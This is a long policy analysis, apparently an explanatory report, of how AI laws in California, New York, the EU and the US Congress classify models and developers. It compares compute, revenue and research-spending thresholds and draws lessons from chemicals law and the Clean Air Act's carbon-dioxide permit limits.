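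Hooker doubts that compute can reliably show even which models deserve attention, because the relation between compute and risk is changing quickly and researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale. Hooker gives many examples of small models that beat large ones, such as Aya 23 8B, which easily outperforms BLOOM 176B though it has only 4.5% as many parameters. Hooker also warns that vague rules for counting operations leave loopholes, and would prefer an index of several measures with thresholds that adjust automatically. Heim and Koessler reply that this criticism overlooks the limited role of compute thresholds in existing rules.

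The arguments on both sides have weaknesses. Hooker's examples mostly compare parameter counts, but training compute also depends on the amount of data. A model with 8 billion parameters uses as much compute as one with 80 billion if it trains on ten times as many tokens. According to Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, Hooker at the time headed a research group at Cohere, which develops language models and has a stake in how governments regulate them. Heim and Koessler expected any change in the relation between compute and risk to be gradual, which looks optimistic now that Kimi K2.5 has matched Grok 4.

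Bommasani and colleagues take a middle position. They conclude that compute "should not be used alone". They cite better algorithms, the growth of inference, the difficulty of accounting for distillation, and the fact that compute does not measure how widely a model is used. They think that if legislators use compute at all, it may work best as an easy first filter. They are no more enthusiastic about the usual measures of a developer's size, such as headcount.

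The measurements from 2026 support the defenders' point that compute is a reasonable guide to which model will first reach a new level of ability, because advances at the top still depend mostly on scale. They also support Hooker's point that compute is a poor guide to which models have reached that level a year or two later. Regulators can therefore use a compute threshold for early warning of new dangers, but they cannot rely on one to ensure that every dangerous model has safeguards.

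AISI found that the best open-weight models it had tested by mid-2026 matched the cyber abilities of closed models released only 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap had been 6 to 10 months for models from most of 2025. In October, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the gap at 6 to 7 months. AISI cautions that open models may not match the unusually large advances of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. If they do, defenders will have had about half a year to fix the flaws those models can find.

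Heim and Koessler's plan, which uses a compute threshold to decide which models must be tested, corrects over-inclusion much better than under-inclusion. If a harmless model falls above the threshold, testing can show that it is harmless, and the developer loses only the cost of the tests. But a dangerous model below the threshold does not have to be tested, so the mistake remains.

Capable models trained with relatively little compute are a reason to set a first filter low and keep its duties light. The threshold would have to be around 4 × 10^24 operations, less than half the European one, to include both DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. It would also cover many weaker models, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that the number of models above any fixed threshold will keep growing.

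### Lessons from chemicals law

AI regulators could look for dangerous models below the compute threshold by running a short set of tests on promising candidates, then requiring a full evaluation of any that did well. Annex III of REACH similarly uses signs of hazard to pick out chemicals sold in small amounts.

A regulator can test an open-weight model without the developer's help. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, and its report is dated 8 July 2026, about three weeks after the model's release. Anyone testing a closed model needs the developer to grant access, and needs the safeguards switched off to measure what the model can do.

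Hazard-weighted thresholds are harder to copy for AI. EPA could set a threshold of 10 pounds for mercury because a pound of mercury is equally toxic in every factory, and a firm can look up the threshold before it buys any. Regulators could not list the danger per operation of training compute in the same way, because two models from the same developer can differ in efficiency by a factor of 41. Someone has to test each model and retest it after large improvements.

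The results also depend on how well the testers run the tests. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower on mathematics without a special prompt from Z.ai, and AISI thinks it probably underestimated the open models slightly because it did not tune its methods to them. Developers may instead overestimate their own models. Z.ai rated GLM-5.2's coding ability roughly between Claude Opus 4.7's and Opus 4.8's, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on an unpublished software test.

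Timing is the greatest difficulty. A chemical regulator who discovers a hazard late can still stop further sales, and the quantity already sold limits the damage. But a developer cannot recall released model weights, and anyone with a copy can make more. CAISI's three weeks would have been too long if GLM-5.2 had been able to help someone cause a catastrophe. Testers need to examine a model that dangerous before its release, so the regulator must know it exists. A compute threshold can provide that notice while the developer is still planning the training run, but only for models large enough to cross it.

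## Revenue and research spending as tests for AI developers

Compute thresholds classify models, but many safety duties fall on companies, such as writing safety plans, securing servers and reporting accidents. Several American laws and bills therefore classify companies too, usually by revenue. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 2026, was the first state law to require safety disclosures from frontier developers. Its heaviest duties apply only to companies that exceed both a compute threshold and a revenue threshold.

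### California's two tiers

According to a September analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), a frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or started to. A *large frontier developer* is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

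| Subject | Frontier developer with revenue up to $500 million | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Report when releasing a model | Release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions | The same, plus summaries of catastrophic risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators |
| Published framework for managing catastrophic risk | Not required | Required, with a yearly review |
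| Risks from using models inside the company | No regular report | Summary to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months |
| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The same |
| Whistleblowers | No retaliation | The same, plus an anonymous internal channel |

The most important of these duties is to publish a framework explaining how the developer decides whether a model is dangerous, what it does if so, and how it protects the model's weights from theft. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its published framework but does not prescribe a level of safety.

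The revenue line also affects enforcement. The committee describes a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation for large frontier developers that fail to publish a document, report an incident or follow their own framework. Smaller frontier developers do not face this penalty, so their duties to publish and report are much weaker in practice.

California's privacy law covers a business that meets any one of three tests, so each test adds companies. SB 53 imposes its full duties only on developers that meet both its compute and revenue tests, so the revenue test can only exempt companies. It can spare a small developer an unnecessary burden, but it cannot cover a dangerous model that the compute threshold misses.

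### How the revenue threshold reached $500 million

SB 53 replaced an earlier bill, SB 1047, which covered models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, partly on the grounds that "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous". As of early July 2025, SB 53 used the same compute threshold and had no revenue test.

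In another analysis, dated 16 July, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) explains why legislators added a revenue threshold. The committee cites the California Report's conclusion that compute is best used as an initial filter, then proposes a threshold of $100 million in revenue to avoid burdening smaller start-ups. The figure came from a proposal that Anthropic, itself a frontier developer, had published nine days earlier.

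By September the threshold had risen to $500 million. According to the committee's later analysis, this was one of several changes made "to address opposition concerns". Legislators also dropped a requirement for independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The increase was therefore a political concession, and the analysis does not link the new threshold to any estimate of risk.

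The same amendments created the lower tier, so they applied full duties to fewer companies but extended basic duties to some that previously had none. Suppose three companies have each trained a frontier model, and their revenues are $50 million, $300 million and $2 billion. Under the July amendments, the first had no duties and the other two had full duties. Under the final law, the first two have basic duties and only the third has full duties.

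Fixed compliance costs are a weak reason for the revenue test at present. If a framework costs $2 million a year to write and maintain, a company with $100 million in revenue would spend 2% of it on compliance. But any frontier developer has already paid for a training run of 10^26 operations, which costs about $70 million in chip time at the 2024 prices that Heim and Koessler used. An earlier version of SB 53 included a finding that the compute threshold captured only highly resourced developers, but the committee's July amendments deleted it.

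A revenue test may become more useful as cheaper chips let more small companies cross 10^26 operations with models well behind the frontier. It would exempt these companies from the full duties without any change to the compute threshold.

### New York's change of test

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally sorted developers by how much they spent on computing. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. She objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The amendments, signed on 27 March 2026, aligned the definitions with California's.

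The table draws on Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Details of the original test for distilled models come from Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

| What the law defines | December 2025 version | March 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | More than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of compute | More than 10^26 operations |
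| Model distilled from a frontier model | Covered if distillation cost at least $5 million | No separate coverage |
| Developer with the full duties | More than $5 million spent on one frontier model and $100 million on all of them | More than $500 million in yearly revenue, including affiliates |

Dropping the $100 million cost floor widened the definition of a frontier model. At $70 million for 10^26 operations, a model would have needed about 1.4 × 10^26 operations to reach that floor, so one trained with 1.2 × 10^26 would have fallen outside the original law. As computing became cheaper, the floor would have excluded even larger models. At half that price, a model would have needed about 2.9 × 10^26 operations to cost $100 million.

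The loss of coverage for distilled models matters less than it appears, because a company that spent $8 million distilling someone else's model, and nothing else on frontier models, would not have met the $100 million test for developers. The original law therefore covered distillation only by companies that were already spending heavily, and not by the low-budget imitators that make distillation a problem for compute thresholds.

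The change to the developer test could have a larger effect. Under the original law, a laboratory that had spent $300 million training frontier models but had no revenue would have had the full duties. Such a laboratory now has only the basic ones.

New York's amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It no longer requires independent audits or forbids releasing a model that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days. The maximum penalty for a repeat violation is $3 million.

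New York has also added a register. Under New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the regulator's costs to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The regulator must publish a list of the companies that file, so competitors and journalists can see if one is missing. California has no equivalent register, so they would find it much harder to notice a company there that wrongly claimed to be below the revenue threshold.

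### Illinois and the federal bills

Illinois's SB 315 has the same core duties on safety frameworks, transparency and incident reporting as the California and New York laws, according to AEI. One major difference, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, is that Illinois requires developers to have outside experts evaluate their models. Legislators in California and New York removed similar requirements before finalizing their laws.

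An outside evaluation adds a fixed cost, so the break-even argument supports a higher size threshold for requiring one than for requiring a basic report. However, evaluation is the duty most likely to reveal that a small developer's model is dangerous.

The main federal bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), would create three levels of duties. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it on 23 July 2026. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026), which relies on a summary from the sponsors, says that the bill defines frontier models by a threshold of more than 10^26 operations and increases duties with the size of the developer. Large frontier developers would have to publish a safety framework, and the very largest would also have to hire licensed outside verifiers. The Commerce Department could adjust the thresholds by regulation, whereas changing California's thresholds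 requires the state legislature to pass a new law.

The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027. It grew out of a broader proposal by the same two sponsors, the Great American AI Act. In December 2026 that proposal was still a discussion draft that nobody had formally introduced, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). The draft would override, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. If Congress enacted it as written, the federal threshold would matter more than any state threshold, because state law might not cover a developer that fell below the federal one.

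### The case for regulating the company

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed that frontier AI rules should apply to large developers instead of to individual models above a compute threshold. The rules would identify these developers by a measure such as yearly spending on AI research.

This approach has two main attractions. First, some risks do not come from any single released model. A thief might steal research methods or unreleased weights, and a company might let an untested model run its own experiments. Good security and management reduce these risks whichever model is involved.

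Second, under a company-based rule, a developer's duties would not lapse when it found a way to train with less compute. Suppose a large developer trains a model with 8 × 10^24 operations that is as capable as its older model trained with 10^26. SB 53 requires a framework for the older model but not the new one, although the same people built both and the dangers are similar. A company-based rule could cover both models.

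SB 53 was closer to this approach in July 2025. A developer qualified by training one model above 10^26 operations, and its safety plan then had to cover its other general-purpose models. The developer could leave a model out by explaining why it posed no material catastrophic risk. The September amendments limited the duties to frontier models, which removed most of the advantage of sorting by company.

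In a passage reproduced in the committee's September analysis, the California Report calls generic developer thresholds, such as those based on company size, "generally undesirable given the current AI landscape". It argues that small companies can build influential and risky models, as the Chinese developer DeepSeek did, and that a size threshold could cover a huge firm in another industry that is only experimenting with AI.

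The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups quoted this passage in a letter about SB 53, arguing that the bill should focus on "model risk, not developer size". They were right that revenue is a poor guide to a model's danger, but DeepSeek doesn't illustrate the harm done by the revenue test well. DeepSeek-V3.2 used only about 4% of the bill's compute threshold, so it would be exempt even if California abolished the revenue test.

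The second concern does not apply to SB 53 either, because the law only covers companies that train frontier models. A supermarket chain with $50 billion in revenue has no duties under it if the chain only trains a small model to predict demand for milk.

The California Report also criticizes "customary" measures that ignore how the AI industry works. This criticism applies less to Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal because spending on frontier AI research is a more specific measure than revenue or staff numbers.

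### Hard cases for a revenue test

Suppose a laboratory raises $2 billion from investors, trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and uses it only for its own research. Investment does not count as revenue, so the laboratory is in California's lower tier. It does not have to publish a release report, because it has not released anything. It also does not have to send the state summaries of the risks from internal use, because that duty applies only to large frontier developers. The state therefore gets no routine information about the model, although all of the model's risk comes from internal use. The laboratory would still have to report a critical safety incident, and its employees would have whistleblower protection.

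The same problem can affect a company whose revenue is growing quickly. If a developer earned $400 million in 2026 and earns $3 billion in 2027, it does not become a large frontier developer until January 2028. It could release several models before then. Legislators could shorten this delay by measuring revenue over the latest four quarters, or by also counting the money a company has raised.

A laboratory with $10 million in revenue counts as large if it belongs to a group with $100 billion in revenue. This aggregation rule stops the group from avoiding the full duties by moving its AI team into a separate company.

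Deciding who counts as an affiliate is the difficult part. Laws usually define affiliates by control, so an investor that owns 30% of a laboratory and supplies all its chips may not count. A group could therefore sell most of its shares in a laboratory but keep a contract to use the laboratory's models. Payments under the contract would count towards the laboratory's own revenue, but the group could keep them below $500 million and provide the rest of the money as loans or investment. California's regulators would have to look at who funds and directs the laboratory as well as who owns it.

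A developer that gives away an open-weight model earns less than one that sells access, so some of the developers with the least control over misuse also have the lowest revenue. If such a company earns $30 million and trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, its release report has to list the model's languages and intended uses, but not the results of any tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a weapon.

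Legislators could fix this by requiring every frontier developer to summarise its risk assessments before releasing weights. That rule would still not cover Kimi K2.5, which was trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations. Only a lower compute threshold or a capability test would cover that model.

Companies have little reason to hold down their sales to avoid SB 53's extra duties, and the lighter those duties are, the less any avoidance matters. Suppose the duties cost $3 million a year and a developer keeps 20 cents of each additional dollar of revenue as profit. Holding revenue at $500 million would raise its profit only if revenue would otherwise have been less than $515 million. Few companies will be in such a narrow range for long, so bunching like that seen among hog farms is unlikely.

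### Research spending in SB 27

A California bill introduced on 7 December 2026 would impose much heavier duties and uses a different measure of company size. Senator Josh Becker's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, is meant to slow the development of frontier AI. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, describes the bill's scope and main provisions.

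SB 27 applies its main restrictions to a "very large frontier developer". This is a company that has spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research over the past 12 months, counting computing and staff pay, and has trained at least one model with more than 10^25 operations. From April 2027 such a company would face two restrictions:

- It could use only a limited share of its computing power for frontier AI research, including training, experiments and running AI agents.
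- For a set period after finishing a frontier model, it could not use the model to automate frontier research. It could still test the model, sell access to it and use it for safety work.

The bill leaves both the share and the waiting period blank for now. It would also require regular reports on each company's models and use of computing power, and would let the Office of Emergency Services impose further limits from July 2027.

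Research spending is a much better test than revenue for a laboratory without products. A laboratory that spends $1.2 billion a year on frontier research is covered even if it never sells anything, while a software company with $50 billion in revenue that spends $300 million on such research is not. The test suits a law meant to slow frontier research, because it measures spending on that activity. It is less suited to finding every dangerous model, since a developer that copies others' methods may need to spend far less than $1 billion to build one.

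The drawback of using research spending is that it is harder to measure than revenue. A company usually wants investors to see high revenue, but it has no such reason to report high spending on frontier research if the number brings restrictions. It would also have to divide shared costs, because the same engineer may work on a new training method and a customer's problem, and the same chips may run experiments and serve customers.

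Developers would have a strong incentive to avoid SB 27, because a company could lose its lead over competitors if its research were limited. A developer that spends $1.05 billion might cut $60 million to get under the $1 billion threshold. One that spends $10 billion could not realistically cut its research by nine-tenths, but it could try to reclassify the work. The definitions of "research" and "frontier" may therefore matter more than the dollar threshold.

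### Objections from the AI Futures Project

Lifland and colleagues support SB 27 and have advised one of its sponsors, the Secure AI Project. Their main objection to its scope is that both restrictions cover only models trained with more than 10^25 operations, so a company could do its research with smaller models. They think a new model below that threshold could already outperform the older, larger models that the company would be allowed to use after a waiting period of several months.

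The evidence for this is mixed. Even if training efficiency improves sixfold a year, the fastest of the estimates cited earlier, a model trained with 10^25 operations would match one trained six months earlier with about 2.4 × 10^25, which is well below what the largest models use. But Kimi K2.5, trained with far fewer than 10^25 operations, matched Grok 4 six months after Grok 4's release, so individual developers can sometimes do much better than average. A company that owns the strongest model could also try to distil it into a smaller one. The bill would stop the company from using a new model's output to improve frontier training, but it does not define a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations as a frontier model.

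The same threshold creates a second loophole. According to Lifland and colleagues, the $1 billion test counts only research on models above 10^25 operations. Suppose a company spends $6 billion a year on AI research and attributes $5.2 billion of it to small experiments. Only the remaining $800 million counts, so the company is exempt, even if it plans to use the results of those experiments in its next large model.

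*Outsourcing.* A start-up could use a large developer's newest model for AI research without a waiting period, and the start-up's computing would not count towards the large developer's limit. Lifland and colleagues worry that the results would then reach the large developer. Hog companies benefit from a similar gap when their contract farmers each stay below the federal threshold. Legislators could count research that a developer commissions, funds or has a right to use, but this would not cover a start-up that does the research independently and later sells it.

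The bill would measure computing in operations and let each company choose how to count them. A chip can perform more operations a second when it handles numbers with less precision, so the total depends on which precision the company uses. Suppose the limit on research is 40%, and a company uses half its chips for customers and half for research. If each half counts as 10 units, research takes up 50% and exceeds the limit. If another method counts the research chips as only 5 units, research takes up 5 of 15 units, or 33%, and the company complies without changing how it uses its chips. Lifland and colleagues add that companies with a wider mix of chips would have more room to do this, which would be unfair to the others.

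A regulator could reduce the problem by publishing one counting method for each type of chip, but it would also need to check the results. Lifland and colleagues point out that independent verification of the companies' reports would begin only in October 2028, 18 months after the limit on research takes effect, and that the regulator would have no power to audit companies in the meantime.

Early reactions to SB 27 mostly concerned whether California should slow AI research, and how. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, endorsed the bill because self-improving AI systems could be less than a year away. Mowshowitz also expected complaints that the bill would protect the leading companies from competition, and argued that restrictions on those companies alone put them at a disadvantage. The commentator known as Roon supported other parts of the bill but worried about limiting research to a fraction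 of a company's computing power.

These reactions do not resolve the problem of smaller models. Lifland and colleagues recommend removing or revising the exemption for models below 10^25 operations. Such exemptions are usually meant to protect start-ups and universities, but SB 27 already protects them by restricting only companies that spend more than $1 billion. Legislators could count all of a company's spending on general-purpose AI towards that figure and restrict its research regardless of model size. They could keep the requirement that the company has trained at least one model above 10^25 operations, so that the law would not mistakenly cover a carmaker that spends billions on self-driving software.

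## Revising a threshold and correcting individual cases

A threshold that suits an industry when legislators write it may no longer suit it a few years later. Legislators can prepare for this by giving somebody the power to change the threshold, or by letting regulators correct individual cases that the threshold misclassifies. Congress did neither for the main permit limits in the Clean Air Act, and this caused problems when the EPA began to regulate carbon dioxide.

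### The Clean Air Act's limits and carbon dioxide

Under the Act, a large factory needs one permit to build or expand and another to operate. These requirements begin at emissions of 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year, depending on the permit and the industry. EPA's *Prevention of Significant Deterioration and Title V Greenhouse Gas Tailoring Rule*, a 2010 fact sheet, explains that those limits are appropriate for pollutants such as lead and sulphur dioxide but not feasible for greenhouse gases, which factories emit in much higher volumes. A ton of carbon dioxide also does far less harm than a ton of sulphur dioxide, so the formula T = H/h gives carbon dioxide a far higher threshold.

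The Supreme Court held in 2007 that greenhouse gases are air pollutants under the Act. EPA limited greenhouse gas emissions from new cars in April 2010, which by its reading of the law meant that the permit rules would automatically cover these gases from January 2011. The table shows the consequences, as presented in EPA (2015), under the old limits and under the higher ones EPA adopted instead.

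| | Limits of 100 and 250 tons | EPA's higher limits |
|---|---|---|
| Sources that need an operating permit | 6 million | 15,550 |
| Construction permit decisions a year that deal with greenhouse gases | 82,000 | 1,600 |
| Yearly cost of operating permits to the authorities | $21 billion | $69 million |
| Yearly cost of construction permits to the authorities | $1.5 billion | $36 million |
| Share of greenhouse gases from stationary sources covered | 78% | 67% |

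The old limits would have required nearly 400 times as many operating permits to cover another 11 percentage points of emissions. The extra permits would have gone to places such as small farms and restaurants, and EPA expected the workload to overwhelm the state and local offices that issue them.

EPA's solution, the Tailoring Rule, set the limit at 100,000 tons for new plants and 75,000 tons for expansions. It added six gases together, weighting each by its warming effect, so the limit was also a hazard-weighted threshold with an aggregation rule. For the first six months, only plants that needed a permit for another pollutant had to deal with their greenhouse gases. From July 2011, greenhouse gases alone could make a permit necessary. EPA planned to consider lower limits later, but promised not to go below 50,000 tons before the end of April 2016.

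### Why the Supreme Court rejected EPA's numbers

In June 2014, the Court ruled five to four in *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA* that a plant could not need a permit solely because of its greenhouse gases, as Legal Planet's *U.S. Supreme Court Renders Split Decision in Major Climate Change Case* (2014) reports. Both sides agreed that 100 tons was an absurd limit for carbon dioxide. EPA had concluded that it should change the limit, but the majority concluded that Congress could not have meant greenhouse gases to trigger these permits, according to Center for Progressive Reform's *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA*. Congress had designed the permits for "a relative handful of large sources", as Environmental Law Reporter's *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2014) puts it.

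The Court did not let EPA save its reading of the Clean Air Act by changing the Act's thresholds. It held, in a passage that LexBlog quotes, that "an agency may not rewrite clear statutory terms" to suit its own view of how a law should work. The Act set precise limits and did not give EPA the power to change them. EPA had a stronger legal basis when it lowered the reporting thresholds for mercury and PCBs in 1999, because the law behind the Toxics Release Inventory let it set a "different" threshold.

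EPA lost less in practice than in law because seven justices let it regulate greenhouse gases from plants that need a permit anyway for another pollutant. EPA estimated that those plants accounted for 15,000 of the 15,550 operating permits and 700 of the 1,600 yearly construction decisions.

The remaining rules are now in doubt for a different reason. In February 2026 EPA repealed its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health. The repeal ended the limits for vehicles but did not directly affect those for factories and power stations, according to Foley & Lardner's *Trump Administration Repeals Endangerment Finding*. Opponents have sued, as Mondaq's *The Future of Climate Change Regulation and Litigation* notes. If the repeal survives in court, construction permits may no longer have to address greenhouse gases at all, according to Trinity Consultants' *EPA Recission of the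 2009 Endangerment Finding Is Final*. Spencer Fane's *Rescission of the Clean Air Act Endangerment Finding* lists the Tailoring Rule among the regulations that EPA will probably repeal next.

### How many AI models will cross 10^26

The AI threshold of 10^26 operations may also come to cover far more models than its drafters expected. Epoch AI projects roughly 30 notable models above it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, according to the Center for Data Innovation. That is growth of almost 90% a year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* similarly forecasts 45 to 148 models by the end of 2028.

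These forecasts are hard to check against the models released in 2026, because developers often keep their training compute secret. A public count would therefore miss some of the models most likely to be above the threshold, such as GPT-5.5. California could have solved this by asking developers for the figure, but Goodwin (2025) lists what SB 53 requires in a release report, and training compute is not included.

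The Center for Data Innovation argues that a threshold meant for a handful of models should not cover a couple of hundred. The Clean Air Act had the same problem on a larger scale, but the comparison is limited. The restaurants that would have needed permits were small emitters in 2010 and would have stayed small. A model trained with 10^26 operations in 2030, however, will probably be much more capable than Grok 3, the first model known to have crossed that line, because developers will have better algorithms. If Grok 3 was capable enough to deserve attention, so are most of the 200. The forecast increase in covered models is therefore a problem mainly for a law meant to cover only the leading ones.

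The work also grows more slowly than the number of models. Most of SB 53's duties apply to developers rather than to individual models, and one safety framework can cover ten models from the same company.

### Powers to change the number

The table compares who can change the threshold under several laws and bills.

| Law or bill | Threshold | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Clean Air Act permits | 100 or 250 tons | Congress |
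| EU AI Act | 10^25 operations | European Commission |
| California's SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | 10^26 operations and $100 million | A state agency could have reset the compute figure from 2027 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 operations | State legislature |
| FRONTIER Act (federal bill) | 10^26 operations | Commerce Department |

California's legislators considered letting an official revise the threshold but decided against it. According to an analysis by the California Assembly, SB 1047 would have created a Frontier Model Division to set the compute figure but kept the $100 million cost test. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that early drafts of SB 53 let the Attorney General adjust the definitions by regulation. The final version replaced that power with yearly advice to the legislature.

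The advice comes from the state's Department of Technology. By 1 January each year, starting in 2027, it must recommend whether and how to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* reproduces the factors that it has to consider:

- similar thresholds in federal law and international standards
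- the views of academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies
- whether a developer can tell before training or releasing a model that the law will cover it
- how simple the test is to apply
- whether outsiders can check the result

Four of these factors concern convenience or consistency with other rules, and none concerns how many dangerous models the definition misses. The department can still consider that question, because its recommendations must reflect technological developments and the scientific literature. But the law directs it to keep the definition of a frontier model "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", a standard that depends on how a model ranks against others. A model can fall far behind the frontier and still be able to help someone cause a catastrophe.

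The department stopped taking public input on 1 June 2026. As of August, the first recommendations were due on 1 January 2027 and none had been filed, according to *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* in California Agency Reports, the state's register of such reports.

SB 53 was signed at the end of September 2025 and took effect the following January. If the legislature acted on the January 2027 recommendations on the same schedule, the new threshold would apply from January 2028, a year after they were made. If training efficiency triples in that year, an ability that took 10^26 operations to train at the start would take about 3.3 × 10^25 by the end.

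The EU's process is faster in principle. The AI Act lets the Commission change the threshold by a delegated act, a regulation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. The Act lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for a change. The Commission had not used this power by late August 2026, when the Center for Data Innovation still gave the threshold as 10^25.

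An agency that can correct a threshold quickly can also weaken it quickly, as the CFPB did with its designation procedures. Legislators can limit this risk by fixing a range. For example, a statute could let an agency set the threshold anywhere between 10^24 and 10^27 operations if it publishes its reasons. The agency would then have the clear authority that EPA lacked, but it could not abolish the rule by choosing a number that no model will reach.

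### Correcting single models: the EU's presumption and designation

The AI Act also provides a way to correct the classification of a single model. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk unless the developer shows otherwise, which is called a *rebuttable presumption*. The developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks and can then try to show that the model's capabilities are inferior to those of the most advanced models.

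The Commission can designate a model below the threshold on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria, which include the number of parameters, the quality and size of the training data, the results of capability tests and the number of users. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 businesses in the EU are registered users. That criterion works poorly for open-weight models, because a company can download one without registering.

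Rebuttal and designation correct opposite errors. A new model that used as much compute as GPT-4 (2.1 × 10^25 operations) and performed no better would be presumed to belong in the stricter tier, but its developer would have a good case for rebutting that presumption. Kimi K2.5 is below the threshold although it matched Grok 4, so only a designation could bring it into the stricter tier.

Rebuttal should work more reliably than designation, because the developer of a harmless model above the threshold has the evidence and a reason to present it. When a model below the threshold is dangerous, nobody with the same knowledge has a reason to ask for its designation, so the Commission has to notice the model, test it and build a case, as American officials do with small finance companies.

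The threshold still matters even if individual cases can be corrected, because it determines whether the developer or the regulator loses when the evidence is unclear. Suppose 40 models are above the threshold and 40 are below it, and tests give a clear answer for half of each group. The 20 unclear cases above the threshold keep the stricter duties, and the 20 below it remain exempt. Lowering the threshold moves the burden of proof from the regulator to the developer for every model between the old and new thresholds.

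The standard for rebuttal compares a model with the most advanced ones, so the case for an exemption improves as competitors advance, even if the model remains as dangerous as before. A model that could help someone make a virus in 2026 can still do so in 2029, when its developer could truthfully say it is less capable than the most advanced models. The Commission could avoid this problem by also requiring evidence that the model lacks particular dangerous abilities.

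SB 53 does not let a developer argue that a model above 10^26 operations is harmless, or let the state designate a dangerous model below that threshold.

### The dispute over 10^25

On 7 December 2026, less than a month before the first yearly recommendations were due, California Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the ASSURE Act. According to Mowshowitz, the bill would strengthen SB 53 and lower the compute threshold to 10^25 operations.

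The bill would also redefine large developers, which would face its strongest duties, as those that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research (Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act*, 2026). This would cover a well-funded laboratory with no revenue, which SB 53 leaves in the lower tier. Large developers would have to accept evaluators assigned by the state. All developers would have to assess a frontier model for catastrophic risk before using it internally or releasing it.

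On 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for federal safety legislation, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to a federal threshold of 10^25 operations. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his argument that leading models use about 10^27 operations, so the threshold would reach models trained with a hundredth as much. Their developers, he argued, would face costs that larger competitors could absorb more easily.

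Sacks's point about fixed costs is sound, and it counts against a threshold of 10^25 operations. Suppose the basic duties cost $300,000 a year. At the 2024 prices that Heim and Koessler used, that is about 0.4% of the cost of chip time for a run of 10^26 operations, but more than 4% for a run of 10^25. These percentages will rise as chips get cheaper.

The lower threshold is also a poor way to identify capable models. By Epoch AI's estimates, it would add GPT-5 but also the weaker GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and would still miss the more efficient DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* supports the existing thresholds because they keep the law's scope clear and narrow.

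*The case for 10^25.* Better algorithms mean that 10^25 operations can now produce a much more capable model than in 2023, when President Biden's order introduced the threshold of 10^26. If efficiency has tripled each year since then, a model trained with 10^25 operations in late 2026 can do what would have taken about 3 × 10^26 in 2023. By that measure, the 10^25 threshold is less strict than the 10^26 threshold was when it was introduced.

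The objection about small developers also applies only partly to AB 1, because the law's strongest duties depend on research spending. A start-up that spends $20 million a year would have only the basic duties. If it sells its model in the EU, it already has to track whether it crosses 10^25, so the new law adds less to its fixed costs than the full cost of compliance.

People who want to raise the threshold and people who want to lower it can both appeal to what 10^26 operations represented in 2023. It was about five times GPT-4's estimated compute, and it also corresponded to a certain level of ability. Keeping the same margin over the largest models would now require a threshold of about 5 × 10^27, while keeping the same level of ability would require one of a few times 10^24.

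The better choice depends on which duties the threshold triggers. For notifying the state and running a short set of dangerous-capability tests, 10^25 looks reasonable, because each wrongly covered developer loses little. Requiring embedded evaluators at that threshold would be hard to justify without the spending test. Legislators who worry most about models like Kimi K2.5 would need a lower threshold or a power of designation.

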